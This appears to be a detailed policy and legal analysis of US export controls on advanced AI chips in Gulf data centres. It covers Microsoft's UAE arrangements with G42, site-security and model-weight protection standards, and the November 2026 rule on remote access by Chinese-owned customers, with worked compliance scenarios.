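Relying on the UAE also fits badly with Microsoft's promise of digital resilience. Geo News reported wartime attacks on Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain. A Kuwaiti ministry would gain little protection from missiles if its service depended on a data centre in Dubai and the cables leading there. Relying on the UAE also carries a legal risk, because Squire Patton Boggs notes that the country's new status is purely administrative and that the United States can revise it quickly.

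Germany is safer from the war, and Microsoft needs no licence to send chips to its own data centres there. The distance would add perhaps 50 to 100 milliseconds to each exchange, which is acceptable for most written answers. But the service would depend on long cables, some of which run through the Red Sea, where cuts to several cables in September 2025 slowed Microsoft's cloud. The $400 million Microsoft plans to spend on connections would make this option more reliable, but it would not change which data may leave the country.

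Microsoft can combine these options. In Saudi Arabia, it could install a modest number of licensed chips for banks and ministries and send other customers' requests to Dubai. For Kuwait, it could begin with weaker chips and apply for a licence once it has a building. Licensing delays would then mainly affect customers whose data cannot leave the country, who are often the government bodies Microsoft most wants as customers.

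## Meeting the security conditions on a Gulf data centre

A licence to ship advanced AI chips usually requires the data centre's operator to protect the chips for years after they arrive. The operator may have to vet its staff, keep out Chinese equipment, report how many chips it holds and admit American inspectors. But BIS now lets Microsoft receive chips in the UAE without a licence, and Supplement No. 8, the list of approved recipients, contains no security terms for Microsoft's sites. US export rules still restrict who may use the chips and where they may go. Microsoft's main publicly known obligation on guards, staff checks and cybersecurity in the UAE is its contract with G42.

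### Conditions in individual licences

BIS writes conditions for each licence and does not normally publish them. The most detailed public account of a Gulf licence still comes from unnamed sources who described Microsoft's 2024 UAE licence to Axios. They said Microsoft had to keep out staff from arms-embargoed countries, anyone on the Entity List, people physically in China, the Chinese government and anyone working for an organisation headquartered in China. One source said the ban also covered people under US Treasury sanctions.

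These terms presumably restrict remote access as well as entry to the building, since they cover people who are physically in China. It is less clear whether they barred a Chinese citizen who lives in Dubai and works for Microsoft. The licence excluded that employee if "from" an embargoed country refers to nationality, but not if it refers to location and employer, as the examples suggest. The distinction matters because Microsoft says its UAE team of almost 1,000 people includes 40 nationalities.

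Microsoft disclosed only that the September 2025 licences were based on "updated and stringent technology safeguards". In Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025), a Microsoft executive predicted that the company's work on cybersecurity and physical security would help other American companies get licences too.

CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* describes G42 documents that its researchers saw in late 2024. The documents listed US licence requirements, including inspections, computer security monitoring, record keeping and a duty to tell BIS about any breach. The researchers also toured a 21-megawatt data centre that G42 and Khazna had built for Microsoft. They thought the security looked like normal commercial practice, though they could not fully verify G42's claims. The UAE government paid some of the delegation's travel costs,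 but the researchers were fairly sceptical of Emirati promises in the report.

A G42 executive told the researchers that complying with conditions like these had made the company's prices too high and that it was losing customers to less restricted competitors.

Under BIS licensing rules, a licence is void from the day of issue if the applicant obtained it with a false or misleading statement. If a company exaggerated its security plans in its application, any shipments it made under the licence could therefore be unauthorised.

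### The contract between Microsoft and G42

The Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement is, despite its name, a contract between two companies. Microsoft and G42 announced it with Microsoft's investment in April 2024, after consulting the US and UAE governments. According to Microsoft, it requires both companies to meet or exceed US standards in four areas:

- cybersecurity and physical security
- export controls and technology transfer
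- data protection and responsible AI
- checks on customers

Microsoft and G42 have not published the text of their agreement, but Microsoft executives described some of it to Reuters, whose article Free Malaysia Today carried as *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024). G42 has to find out who is using Microsoft's technology, prevent Chinese firms from training AI models with it, and follow US rules as they change. CSIS cites press reports that G42 also may not use Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance, and that it needs Microsoft's permission to share the technology with other governments or armed forces.

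If G42 breaks the agreement, Microsoft can impose financial penalties and enforce them through arbitration in London, without having to rely on Emirati courts. Microsoft could seize G42's assets in many countries, which is a serious threat to a company with international ambitions.

However, Microsoft would have to be willing to enforce its contract with G42. It owns part of G42, depends on a G42 subsidiary for buildings and has its president on G42's board, so a quiet correction would probably suit it better than a public dispute. The US government is not a party to the contract, so it presumably could not take G42 to arbitration if Microsoft chose not to. In 2024 a senior Republican, Michael McCaul, complained that Congress had not received a full briefing on the agreement. Microsoft says it consulted members of both parties during drafting and changed the text in response.

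The agreement may also cover less of Microsoft's own work than its title suggests. In the original announcement, Microsoft wrote about improving security across the two companies' "joint international infrastructure", so a data hall that Microsoft owns and runs alone might fall outside some of the terms.

Removing Chinese equipment was one condition of the partnership. Lim (2024), in *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment*, reported that the White House valued the deal for getting Huawei out of G42. A G42 representative told CSIS that the company had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, although another admitted that much of it had already lost value. Microsoft officials said their staff had watched workers remove Huawei equipment.

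That clean-up covered G42's own facilities. The state-owned telecoms company e& signed a new agreement with Huawei in February 2024 that included data centres. An operator that has promised to keep out Chinese equipment therefore needs to check its network suppliers as well as its own racks.

### What the two governments agreed in May 2025

When Microsoft and G42 signed their contract, the United States and the UAE had no direct agreement on transfers of sensitive AI technology. The two governments announced one in May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* describes joint commitments and a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, beginning with a 1-gigawatt data centre. The campus is to meet "robust US security standards", which the announcement does not list.

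In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, the UAE's ambassador to Washington describes a "Regulated Technology Environment" for approved Emirati organisations that acquire controlled American technology. These organisations are to follow physical and cybersecurity rules and accept regular audits, outside validation and oversight by both governments. This description plainly fits G42, but it is unclear whether it also covers Microsoft's Emirati subsidiary. Neither government has published the rules.

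A joint working group has since met in Washington to align the two countries' security rules. According to UAE Preferred's *US-UAE AI Acceleration Working Group Deepens Ironclad Partnership*, officials discussed a security framework from G42 that builds safeguards into the computing system.

The investment terms are more specific. The White House said the UAE would "invest in, build, or finance" American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, as reported in KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, a Reuters story. A 1-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi would thus require Emirati money for at least another gigawatt in the United States. G42's chief executive has put the cost of data centres and their energy supply at $45 billion a gigawatt. At that price, matching the whole campus would cost

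5 × $45 billion = $225 billion.

The White House statement does not specify a deadline or whether Microsoft-owned data centres in the UAE count towards the total. In any case, the UAE government made the promise, not Microsoft.

No official figure exists for how many chips the UAE may import under the framework. Reuters' unnamed sources said it could be 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. G42's share would be 100,000 a year, almost three times the 35,000 that the Commerce Department authorised for it in November 2025. BIS did not include either the quota or the split in its July 2026 rule, so neither limits what Microsoft can install.

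| Figure or term | Who gave it | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gigawatt campus, starting with 1 gigawatt | US Commerce Department | Official |
| First 200 megawatts planned for 2026 | UAE ambassador | Official |
| Matching data centres in the United States | White House | Official |
| 81,900 A100-equivalents licensed for Microsoft by September 2025 | Microsoft | Official company figure |
| 500,000 chips a year for the UAE, a fifth of them for G42 | Reuters' sources | Unnamed sources |
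| Staff and training bans in Microsoft's 2024 licence | Axios' sources | Unnamed sources |
| $1.7 billion to $2 billion of Chinese hardware removed | G42 representative | Unnamed source |

A framework between governments obliges a company to hire guards only if one of the governments puts that requirement into a law, a licence or a contract. BIS could have done so in July 2026, when it cited the 2025 framework in exempting approved recipients, but it added no site-security terms for them.

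### The validated end-user programme

The terms of the validated end-user programme are the fullest public description of what US officials want from a Gulf data centre, though Microsoft may never use the programme there. BIS published the terms in the Federal Register (2024) and expected only about ten applications.

An applicant has to describe its guards, cybersecurity, staff access, network suppliers and plans for handling security incidents. It must consent to on-site reviews by US officials, and the host government must give assurances. The 2024 rule also called for a list of current and potential customers. By June 2026 this applied only to applicants seeking approval for a single country, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748*. (That application form is separate from Supplement No. 8 to part 740, which lists approved UAE recipients.)

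After approval, the operator reports to BIS by 15 January and 15 July each year on the chips it has received, how it is using them and who its customers are. It can move chips within the country only to another of its own approved sites.

In January 2025 BIS added much more detailed security standards as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. They were still in the regulations in August 2026, as CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* shows.

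| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Building | No windows in the server area; round-the-clock patrols or an intrusion detection system, with a 15-minute response time |
| Cybersecurity | Controls consistent with FedRAMP High, confirmed every year by an outside assessor |
| Staff | No unescorted access for people who have worked for the government, army or intelligence services of China or another D:5 country; extra checks on those who have worked for companies based there |
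| Chinese equipment | No dependence on advanced chips or advanced networking equipment from companies based in D:5 countries |
| Chips | Protection against tampering and seizure, tracked delivery and secure disposal; reports of theft or loss in transit within 30 days |
| Reports | A count of chips at each site every February and August |
| Records and audits | Records kept for five years and open to BIS; cooperation with audits of the site |

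FedRAMP High is the strictest US security standard for cloud services that handle unclassified government data. It requires about 410 controls from a catalogue published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). G42 told the CSIS researchers that it had voluntarily adopted over 100 controls from the same catalogue, so it might have needed to adopt many more to meet the standard. Microsoft's cloud already meets FedRAMP High in the United States, so its main task would be to bring its Gulf buildings and staff up to the same standard.

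The requirement to prevent seizure is the hardest to satisfy in the Gulf, because a company can keep out thieves but can't lawfully resist the host country's police if they have a court order. It could make the chips unusable before the police take them, or rely on the host government's assurances to the US government.

BIS withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, so this table can't be relied on as current law. An operator needs to check whether any of these standards still apply. Morgan Lewis reports that Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that the administration no longer planned to replace the rule.

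The 2024 programme began before the AI Diffusion Rule and did not depend on it. BIS can also write any of the later standards into an individual licence or approval. A company planning a site in Riyadh or Doha would therefore be sensible to use those standards as a guide to what BIS might demand, since windows and network equipment are much cheaper to change during design than after construction.

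### Protecting model weights

Model weights, the files that contain a trained model's parameters, are much easier to steal than chips. A thief would need a lorry to remove a few racks of servers, but a model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Whoever has the weights can run the model on other chips and remove its safety restrictions.

In 2024 Smith told Reuters that a second phase of the G42 deal could involve sending model weights to the UAE. He said operators could not yet encrypt weights while a model was running, and that promising methods were at least a year away. One alternative was a "vault within a vault", a separate, locked part of the data centre for the chips and weights. By November 2025, Microsoft was using its UAE chips to provide models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Running closed models on chips in Abu Dhabi requires having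 their weights there too, so protecting weights in the UAE is now a practical concern.

The January 2025 standards restricted where an operator could store the weights of the most advanced unpublished models. In the Gulf, the site had to be secure and owned or run by a company from the United States or another favoured country. This would allow OpenAI's weights in a hall that Microsoft ran, but not in one that G42 both owned and ran. The operator also had to keep the weights on devices that held no other organisation's data.

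The standards limited how fast information could leave through any connection to the weights. If someone could extract the whole model through a connection within six months, the operator had to restrict that connection to a narrow interface, such as one that only accepts questions and returns answers. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so for the 200-gigabyte model the threshold is

200 billion bytes ÷ 15.8 million seconds ≈ 12,700 bytes a second.

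A model's written answers take up about four bytes per word fragment, so the threshold is roughly 3,200 fragments a second. About 60 simultaneous users would reach it if each received 50 fragments a second, so almost any commercial service would have needed the narrow interface. This wouldn't have been much of a burden, because most companies already sell access to closed models that way. The rule would have affected engineers more, since they often have faster and less restricted connections.

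BIS never enforced these rules, which were tied to a new export control on model weights. An operator should check whether that control survived the November 2026 withdrawal. If it did not, the duty to protect weights probably comes mainly from contracts with the companies that own the models. Those companies have a strong reason to insist on good security, since they could lose much of their business if a model were stolen. But the contracts protect the owners' interests, and an owner may accept a risk that the US government would not.

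### What binds when chips arrive without a licence

The chips remain subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) after Microsoft's approval in the UAE. The July 2026 rule, as published in the Federal Register, keeps the part 744 restrictions on users and uses, and Microsoft may still need authorisation to send the chips abroad or transfer them to a new end user. Egan and colleagues advise companies to continue their full checks on restricted parties, end uses, sanctions and records. The November 2026 rule on remote access adds duties concerning customers from China and other D:5 countries.

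Some other equipment for the site carries extra conditions. As Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* points out, if Microsoft imports thermal cameras under the licence exception Strategic Trade Authorization, it has to meet the exception's terms. These include a signed statement from the recipient before shipment.

None of these rules sets a standard for guards, locks, staff vetting or network equipment. Microsoft could probably install Huawei switches in its own hall in Abu Dhabi without breaking any term of the chip exemption. It has good commercial reasons not to, and the contract with G42 may forbid them in shared facilities.

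Squire Patton Boggs offers a likely explanation for the gap. BIS normally grants A:5 status because it trusts a country, but in the UAE it vets particular companies. Once it decided to trust Microsoft, BIS left the company to secure its own buildings. That is reasonable for an American company with a large security department and many government contracts. It is harder to justify for G42. BIS gave G42 the same exemption until April 2027 without publishing site conditions, less than two years after it had considered strict ones necessary.

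BIS still has some informal power over Microsoft's sites because it can remove a company from the approved list, so Microsoft would be unwise to refuse an inspection even if no licence required it to accept one.

### Whether older chips keep their conditions

Most of the conditions on the chips that Microsoft shipped to the UAE under its older licences have probably ended, because section 750.7(i) of the EAR ends licence conditions once an item no longer needs a licence. A requirement to report to BIS every six months would end, for example, but Microsoft still could not use the chips in ways that part 744 prohibits.

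BIS has applied this section to equipment already in use. BIS's *SNAP-R FAQs* state that when an item shipped to a validated end user no longer needs a licence, the programme's conditions stop applying to new shipments and to the recipient's "ongoing use" of the item.

A cautious lawyer could still reasonably argue that the licence conditions on the strongest chips continued to apply. The FAQ is about changes to the list of controlled goods, whereas in July BIS exempted certain recipients and left the chips on the list. For the strongest chips, BIS only promised not to enforce the licence requirement, so they arguably still needed a licence by law.

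That argument became weaker on 19 November 2026, when BIS withdrew the worldwide licence requirement. Whatever the new text means for unlisted companies in the UAE, Microsoft does not appear to need a licence to receive a GB300 there. The purpose of section 750.7(i) also favours Microsoft, since it would make little sense to keep an old A100 under strict licence terms while a far more powerful GB300 in the same data centre had none.

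The July rule does not mention the conditions of older licences. Microsoft could ask BIS for an advisory opinion before relaxing any of them. The company would still be liable for breaches before the conditions ended, and it must keep the licences and shipping records.

Whether a licence's conditions still apply depends on who holds the chips. If an unlisted company such as Khazna received servers under a licence, the conditions probably still apply, because the company would still need a licence to receive the same servers today. G42's conditions probably ended in July along with Microsoft's. Section 750.7(i) has no provision for restoring them if G42's approval expires in April 2027. BIS could demand new conditions in return for the next licence, which would give it considerable power over a company that wants many more chips.

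Exporters still need licences to send chips to Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait, so chips in those countries remain subject to conditions. Humain must therefore still meet the security and reporting terms attached to its authorisation for 35,000 chips.

### A checklist for a site

The checklist compares a hall that Microsoft runs in the UAE with one that it might run in Saudi Arabia under a licence.

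| Duty | Source | UAE site | Saudi site | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check users and uses | Regulation: part 744 and US sanctions | Yes | Yes | BIS; the Treasury for sanctions |
| Get any authorisation needed to move, sell or hand over chips | Regulation: EAR | Yes | Yes | BIS |
| Keep export records for five years | Regulation: EAR | Yes | Yes | BIS |
| Exclude certain staff and visitors | Individual licence | Probably ended for older chips; none for new ones | If the licence requires it | BIS |
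| Meet set standards for guards, cybersecurity and equipment | Individual licence or validated end-user approval | Probably ended for older chips; none for new ones | If the licence or approval requires it | BIS |
| Report on chips and accept inspections | Individual licence or validated end-user approval | Probably ended for older chips; none for new ones | If the licence requires it; always under validated end-user approval | BIS |
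| Accept audits under the Regulated Technology Environment | US-UAE framework | Unclear for Microsoft; expected of G42 | No | Both governments, by means they have not published |
| Finance matching American data centres | US-UAE framework | Duty of the UAE government | No | The US government, through political pressure |
| Meet US security standards and check customers | Contract between Microsoft and G42 | Yes in joint facilities; unclear elsewhere | Only if the contract covers the site | The two companies; Microsoft can use London arbitration against G42 |
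| Protect model weights | Contracts with model owners; possibly a licence | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract and licence | The model's owner; BIS if a licence covers it |

A single hall in the UAE could hold Microsoft's A100s from the Biden-era licences, its GB300s that arrived without a licence, and racks belonging to G42. Each group could have its own rules about who may touch it, but Microsoft would probably apply the strictest set to the whole hall, because separate guards and entry lists for machines in the same room would cost more than they saved. The old licence conditions could therefore still shape daily work at the site even if BIS can no longer enforce them.

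## Screening customers who use the chips remotely

Physical security can prevent the theft of chips from a data centre in Dubai, but it can't stop a company in Shenzhen from using them remotely. For years such a company could legally rent computing power from chips it could not have bought. In November 2026 BIS closed much of this gap with the remote access rule, which covers data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other D:5 countries, or from Macau.

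### Why renting escaped the chip rules

The EAR mainly cover the movement of goods, software and technical information. When a company in Shenzhen rents a server in Dubai, it sends data and gets results back, but the chips stay in Dubai. BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity this way was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS took a similar view of software that foreigners used on an American server, provided they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

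The opinion mattered little for AI while Chinese companies could buy the chips. After October 2022, it gave them a way around the controls. A Chinese developer that could no longer import 1,000 A100s could rent 1,000 abroad, train an equally good model on them and download it.

In mid-January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to change the law, by an overwhelming majority, as Li reported in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*. BIS instead acted under its existing powers. It still does not treat renting out a chip as an export in itself, but it controls the chip's shipment, and whether a supplier needs a licence now depends partly on who will use the chip remotely. Wiley therefore says the rule narrows the 2009 position without entirely overturning it.

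BIS can also regulate chips that arrived years ago. Under the EAR, a change in an item's end use within one country counts as an in-country transfer, even if the item stays where it is.

### What BIS said about AI training in May 2025

BIS had already tried something narrower in its warning of 13 May 2025 about training AI models for companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. It listed three activities that might need a licence if the person involved knew that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction:

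- shipping chips to a foreign cloud provider that will do the training
- starting such training on chips that a provider already has
- supporting the training as an American, even without supplying any chips

The statement explained how existing restrictions might apply to AI and added no new licence requirement. Its weakness was that a provider can rarely tell whether a model has a military purpose.

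| | May 2025 statement | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Training AI models | Any use, except commercial recommendation systems |
| Must the party know of a military or weapons purpose? | Yes | No |
| Minimum computing power | None | More than 12 million TPP |
| New licence requirement? | No | Yes |

The older restrictions still matter for small customers. A provider that knowingly trains a model for Chinese military intelligence on 50 chips may need a licence, although 50 chips are far too few to trigger the new rule.

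### Which companies count

The rule covers any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. D:5 includes China (which, for US export controls, includes Hong Kong), Russia and Iran, as well as Iraq and Lebanon, whose companies are natural customers for a Gulf cloud region. The rule therefore covers a Lebanese bank as well as a Chinese AI developer, though the bank would rarely need enough computing power for this to matter.

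Whether a customer counts as Chinese depends on where its ultimate parent is based, not on where the user is. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Dubai counts, but a German carmaker's office in Shanghai does not, though other rules might restrict what that office can do. Microsoft's 2024 licence for the UAE was stricter, according to Axios' sources, because it also excluded people who were physically in China.

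Companies with mixed ownership are harder to classify. Suppose a Chinese founder moves an AI company's headquarters to Singapore and keeps 60% of the shares personally. The company no longer has a Chinese headquarters, and because its largest shareholder is a person, it may have no Chinese parent company either. But the Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centre providers and chip exporters to look into "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in D:5 countries or Macau, so their checks have to go beyond the headquarters test. A provider that discovered the founder's stake would have good reason to ask whether the move to Singapore was real.

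### How much computing power is "significant"

The threshold is an aggregate Total Processing Performance (TPP) of more than 12 million. TPP is the same score that decides whether a single chip falls under the controls. A small number of new chips is enough to exceed the threshold.

| Nvidia chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| L40 | 2,896 | 4,144 |
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
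| H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| GB300 (per GPU) | 60,000 | 201 |

Three full racks of GB300s contain 216 GPUs, which is enough to cross the threshold. By September 2025, BIS had licensed chips equivalent to 81,900 A100s for Microsoft in the UAE. Their combined TPP is about 409 million, so a Chinese customer would cross the threshold by renting 3% of that capacity.

A cluster just under the limit is still useful. In theory, 333 B200s can perform about 750,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If they achieve 40% of that in practice, they manage 3 × 10¹⁷ a second. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained V3, a model it released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion word fragments, with 37 billion parameters active for each one. At six operations per active parameter, the training required

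6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

which the 333 B200s could complete in about 127 days. A Chinese company could therefore repeat V3's training in four months without bringing its provider over the threshold. Training a leading model in 2026 takes far more computing power, so the limit is a much bigger obstacle to companies trying to catch up with the best American developers.

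TPP measures speed, so the length of the rental does not seem to matter. A customer that rents 400 B200s for a weekend exceeds the threshold, while one that rents 300 for a year does not.

A provider can't avoid the limit by spreading one customer across several buildings. According to Morrison Foerster, the limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", which are facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The availability zones of one Azure region probably fit that description. It is less clear whether two regions in different countries do. If they do, a Chinese company with 100 B200s in each of four countries would have a total of 14.4 million TPP.

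Counting linked sites together makes technical sense for training, because the chips must constantly exchange results, which is slow across unconnected networks. It works less well for running finished models, because a Chinese company could rent 300 B200s from each of three independent providers and divide its users among them with little loss of speed.

BIS leaves some doubt about whether a provider should count what it supplies to each customer separately or add it all together. Its explanation of the rule refers to access for "an entity", which suggests a separate count for each company, while Morrison Foerster writes of an aggregate supplied to "companies". A cautious provider would count the total it supplies to all its D:5 and Macau customers.

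### Who needs the licence and what they must know

The party that exports, reexports or transfers the chips needs the licence. If Microsoft ships its own servers to Dubai, Microsoft needs the licence. If Nvidia sells servers to G42, Nvidia may need one, depending on what it knows about G42's customers when it ships them. If the chips are already in place and the operator later offers them to a Chinese company, the owner, the operator or another party making the transfer must get a licence.

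The control covers 4A090 servers, related encryption products, associated software and technology, and everything in entry 3A090 except high-bandwidth memory. A foreign-made product can usually fall outside the EAR if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value, but this control disregards that allowance. Morrison Foerster reports that resellers abroad can't rely on the allowance if they know about a prohibited use.

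Like other controls in part 744, this one depends on what the exporter knows or avoids finding out. Microsoft has its own customer records, whereas Nvidia has to ask the operator and would be wise to get the answer in writing.

Existing guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security gives suppliers a good reason to insist on answers. Its warning signs of diversion include a cloud provider that "does not or cannot affirm" that its users are not headquartered in China, and a data centre that cannot confirm it has enough power, cooling and space for the chips it is ordering. A signed statement on these points helps an exporter show that it asked, but offers little protection if the exporter had reason to think the statement was false.

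BIS will review applications case by case, so a Chinese customer above the threshold does not automatically mean a refusal.

### The exemption for recommendation systems

No licence is needed for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products an online shop displays or the next video on a social media app. BIS says these do not pose the same threat to national security. Chinese internet companies run some of the world's largest recommender systems, so the exemption could cover a lot of computing power.

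This part of the rule is also the easiest to abuse. The same chip can rank videos and later train a language model, and a provider that respects its customers' privacy does not normally look at their programs. The provider can still watch for broad patterns of use. Ranking videos involves a stream of small requests that rises and falls with the number of people online, while training a large model tends to keep thousands of chips busy around the clock for weeks. But companies also train their recommendation systems, so a provider could easily mistake one kind of training for the other.

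### When each part takes effect

The rule starts on 19 November 2026. The 90-day period that some accounts mention applies only to operators that already had large Chinese customers.

| Situation | Date |
|---|---|
| New shipments to a data centre that will serve D:5 or Macau companies above the threshold | Licence needed from 19 November 2026 |
| An existing data centre that begins serving them above the threshold | Licence needed from 19 November 2026 |
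| Qualifying shipments already on their way | A 30-day allowance, to 19 December 2026 if it runs from the effective date |
| A data centre that was already serving them above the threshold before publication | Licence needed by 17 February 2027 |

An operator in the last group must obtain its licence, not just apply for one, within the 90 days. This will be difficult, since BIS has 90 days to settle or refer an application and often takes longer. Exporters selling mainly outside China reported a median wait of 135 days to CSIS. With a wait that long, an operator would have had to apply by 5 October, six weeks before BIS released the rule.

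An operator that misses the deadline and continues the service will "face future export restrictions". BIS seems to be threatening to restrict the operator's supply of new chips more than to fine it for the old service. For a Gulf company that plans to expand every year, losing access to the next generation of chips could be worse than a fine.

In May 2026, BIS assured operators that they could keep using existing chips. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), this assurance concerned only the effects of that month's guidance, which came before the new rule. Operators therefore cannot count on it to protect a large Chinese contract after 17 February.

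Morrison Foerster also warns that the new rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier services to Chinese companies were legal. A provider that served such customers before November may therefore want legal advice on its past conduct as well as a licence for future services.

### How the rule reaches Microsoft in the UAE

When the Bureau of Industry and Security approved Microsoft to receive chips in the UAE without a licence, it left in force the restrictions on end users and end uses in part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations. The new control is in section 744.24, within that part, and applies to data centres "wherever located", so Microsoft's approval does not override it. The exclusion for American companies does not exempt Microsoft from the control either, because it concerns only the separate licence requirement for Malaysia and four other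 countries.

Renting to a Chinese customer could affect far more chips than that customer uses. BIS requires a licence for chips destined for a *data centre* that will supply significant computing power to a D:5 or Macau company. Suppose Microsoft rents 400 B200s in Dubai to a Chinese company and then orders 5,000 GB300s for the same site to serve Emirati hospitals. On this wording, it needs a licence for the GB300s too. By taking on one large Chinese customer, Microsoft could lose the main benefit of its July approval at that site, and perhaps at every site linked to it.

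Microsoft could refuse Chinese customers above a certain size, or serve them from a separate data centre with its own network. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider such separation. Refusal is simpler, and Microsoft could probably rent the same chips to other customers, since it has described its problem in the UAE as keeping up with demand.

The US could also penalise the UAE itself. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a downgrade in their export control status. BIS issued that warning only four months after the UAE gained its new status.

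Microsoft already needs a licence for the most powerful chips in Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait, and BIS can use that licence to restrict customers. The new rule makes more difference for chips that arrived without a licence, such as any A100s that Microsoft shipped to Doha before November 2023.

### A Chinese company's Dubai subsidiary trains a model

A technology company in Shenzhen owns a subsidiary in Dubai with an Emirati business licence and 40 local staff. The subsidiary wants to rent 512 B200s from Microsoft for three months to train a language model. The chips have a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 18.4 million, and the subsidiary's ultimate parent is in China, so Microsoft needs a licence before it begins the service. This applies even though the customer, chips and engineers are in Dubai and the model is meant for Arabic-speaking shoppers.

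If the subsidiary asked for 256 B200s instead, the total would be 9.2 million. Microsoft would need a licence under the new rule only if other customers brought the site over the threshold. It would still have to check for military uses and for names on the Entity List.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats buying chips much more strictly than renting them. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed the headquarters test, under which the Dubai subsidiary would need a licence to receive even one B200, although it could rent 333.

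The company could probably also download the finished model's weights to Shenzhen. Morrison Foerster reports that in November BIS removed 4E091, the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, so the download would not need a licence under that entry.

### The same company uses a chatbot

Suppose the subsidiary trains no models but pays for its staff and its parent's staff to use a chatbot that Microsoft runs in Dubai. BIS is concerned about running advanced models as well as training them, and the rule covers indirect access, so the chatbot is not automatically exempt. It falls outside the rule because this use involves too little computing power.

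A B200 could in theory produce about 22,500 word fragments a second with a model of 100 billion parameters. Real systems fall well short of that, so this estimate uses 2,250. If 500 employees each receive 50 fragments a second at the same time, they need 25,000 a second, or 12 chips. Those chips have a combined TPP of 432,000, less than 4% of the threshold. Reaching the threshold would take about 15,000 people receiving answers simultaneously. A popular Chinese app built on the same model might have that many simultaneous users, though an office will not.

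This calculation counts only the customer's share of the chips. A chatbot usually runs on a large pool of chips, and each question goes to whichever one is free. If Microsoft's pool contained 1,000 B200s, somebody could argue that every customer had access to all 36 million TPP. Under that reading, even a single Chinese employee's question would require a licence, which is very unlikely to be what BIS intended. Microsoft could reasonably count only the customer's share, but it would be worth asking BIS to confirm this during the comment period.

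The model's owner may refuse to serve the customer anyway. Anthropic, whose models Microsoft offers in the UAE, announced in September 2025 that it would no longer serve companies majority-owned by Chinese companies.

### A reseller has undisclosed Chinese customers

An Emirati company rents 600 B200s from Microsoft and resells 200 to local businesses and 200 to each of two Chinese AI companies, whose names it does not disclose. Each Chinese company has 7.2 million TPP, which is below the threshold, but together they have 14.4 million.

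If Microsoft adds them together, as a cautious provider would, it needs a licence once it knows about them. Selling through a reseller does not remove this requirement, because the rule covers indirect access. The reseller might also need a licence, because it changed the use of the chips.

The outcome depends on what Microsoft knew or avoided finding out. If the reseller refused to identify its users and Microsoft continued anyway, BIS could infer that Microsoft knew, because BIS has published this as a warning sign. Microsoft would be in a much better position if it had asked for the names and checked them but been deceived by convincing forgeries. Once it discovered the truth, however, it would have to stop or reduce the service, or get a licence, and it should consider a voluntary disclosure to BIS.

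The safest course is to put screening requirements in the reseller's contract. Microsoft could require the reseller to name every customer above a certain size, report changes of ownership, accept audits and cap the total computing power that D:5 and Macau companies can use. Its agreement with G42 already requires G42 to find out who is using Microsoft's technology. A small local reseller may object to giving its customer list to a supplier that could take those customers.

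### What a provider should collect and monitor

A provider can meet most of its duties with information that a careful bank would also want.

| Information | When to check it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Legal name, headquarters, ultimate parent and owners | Before service begins, and after any merger or sale | Decides whether the customer counts |
| A reseller's own customers | Before service begins, and when it adds one | Reveals indirect access |
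| Chips available to each D:5 or Macau customer, across linked sites | Continuously | Shows how close the total is to 12 million TPP |
| Purpose of the computing | Before service begins, and when usage changes sharply | Tests a claimed exemption and may reveal a military use |
| Source of payment and usual login locations | Continuously | Can expose a false account of who the customer is |

The third row is the easiest to automate. A cloud company already records which account uses which chips for billing. It needs to set the alert well below the threshold, since many contracts let customers add capacity automatically. A Chinese company with 200 B200s and the right to double that overnight could cross the threshold before the provider noticed.

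Ownership is harder to check. If a Chinese company buys a Singaporean customer that uses 500 B200s, the customer's status changes on the day of the sale, although its name, address and computing work stay the same. A provider that checks ownership once a year might not notice for months.

In January 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed similar checks in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), which would require American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. The proposal responded to concern about hackers who rent American servers, and did not itself require providers to do anything.

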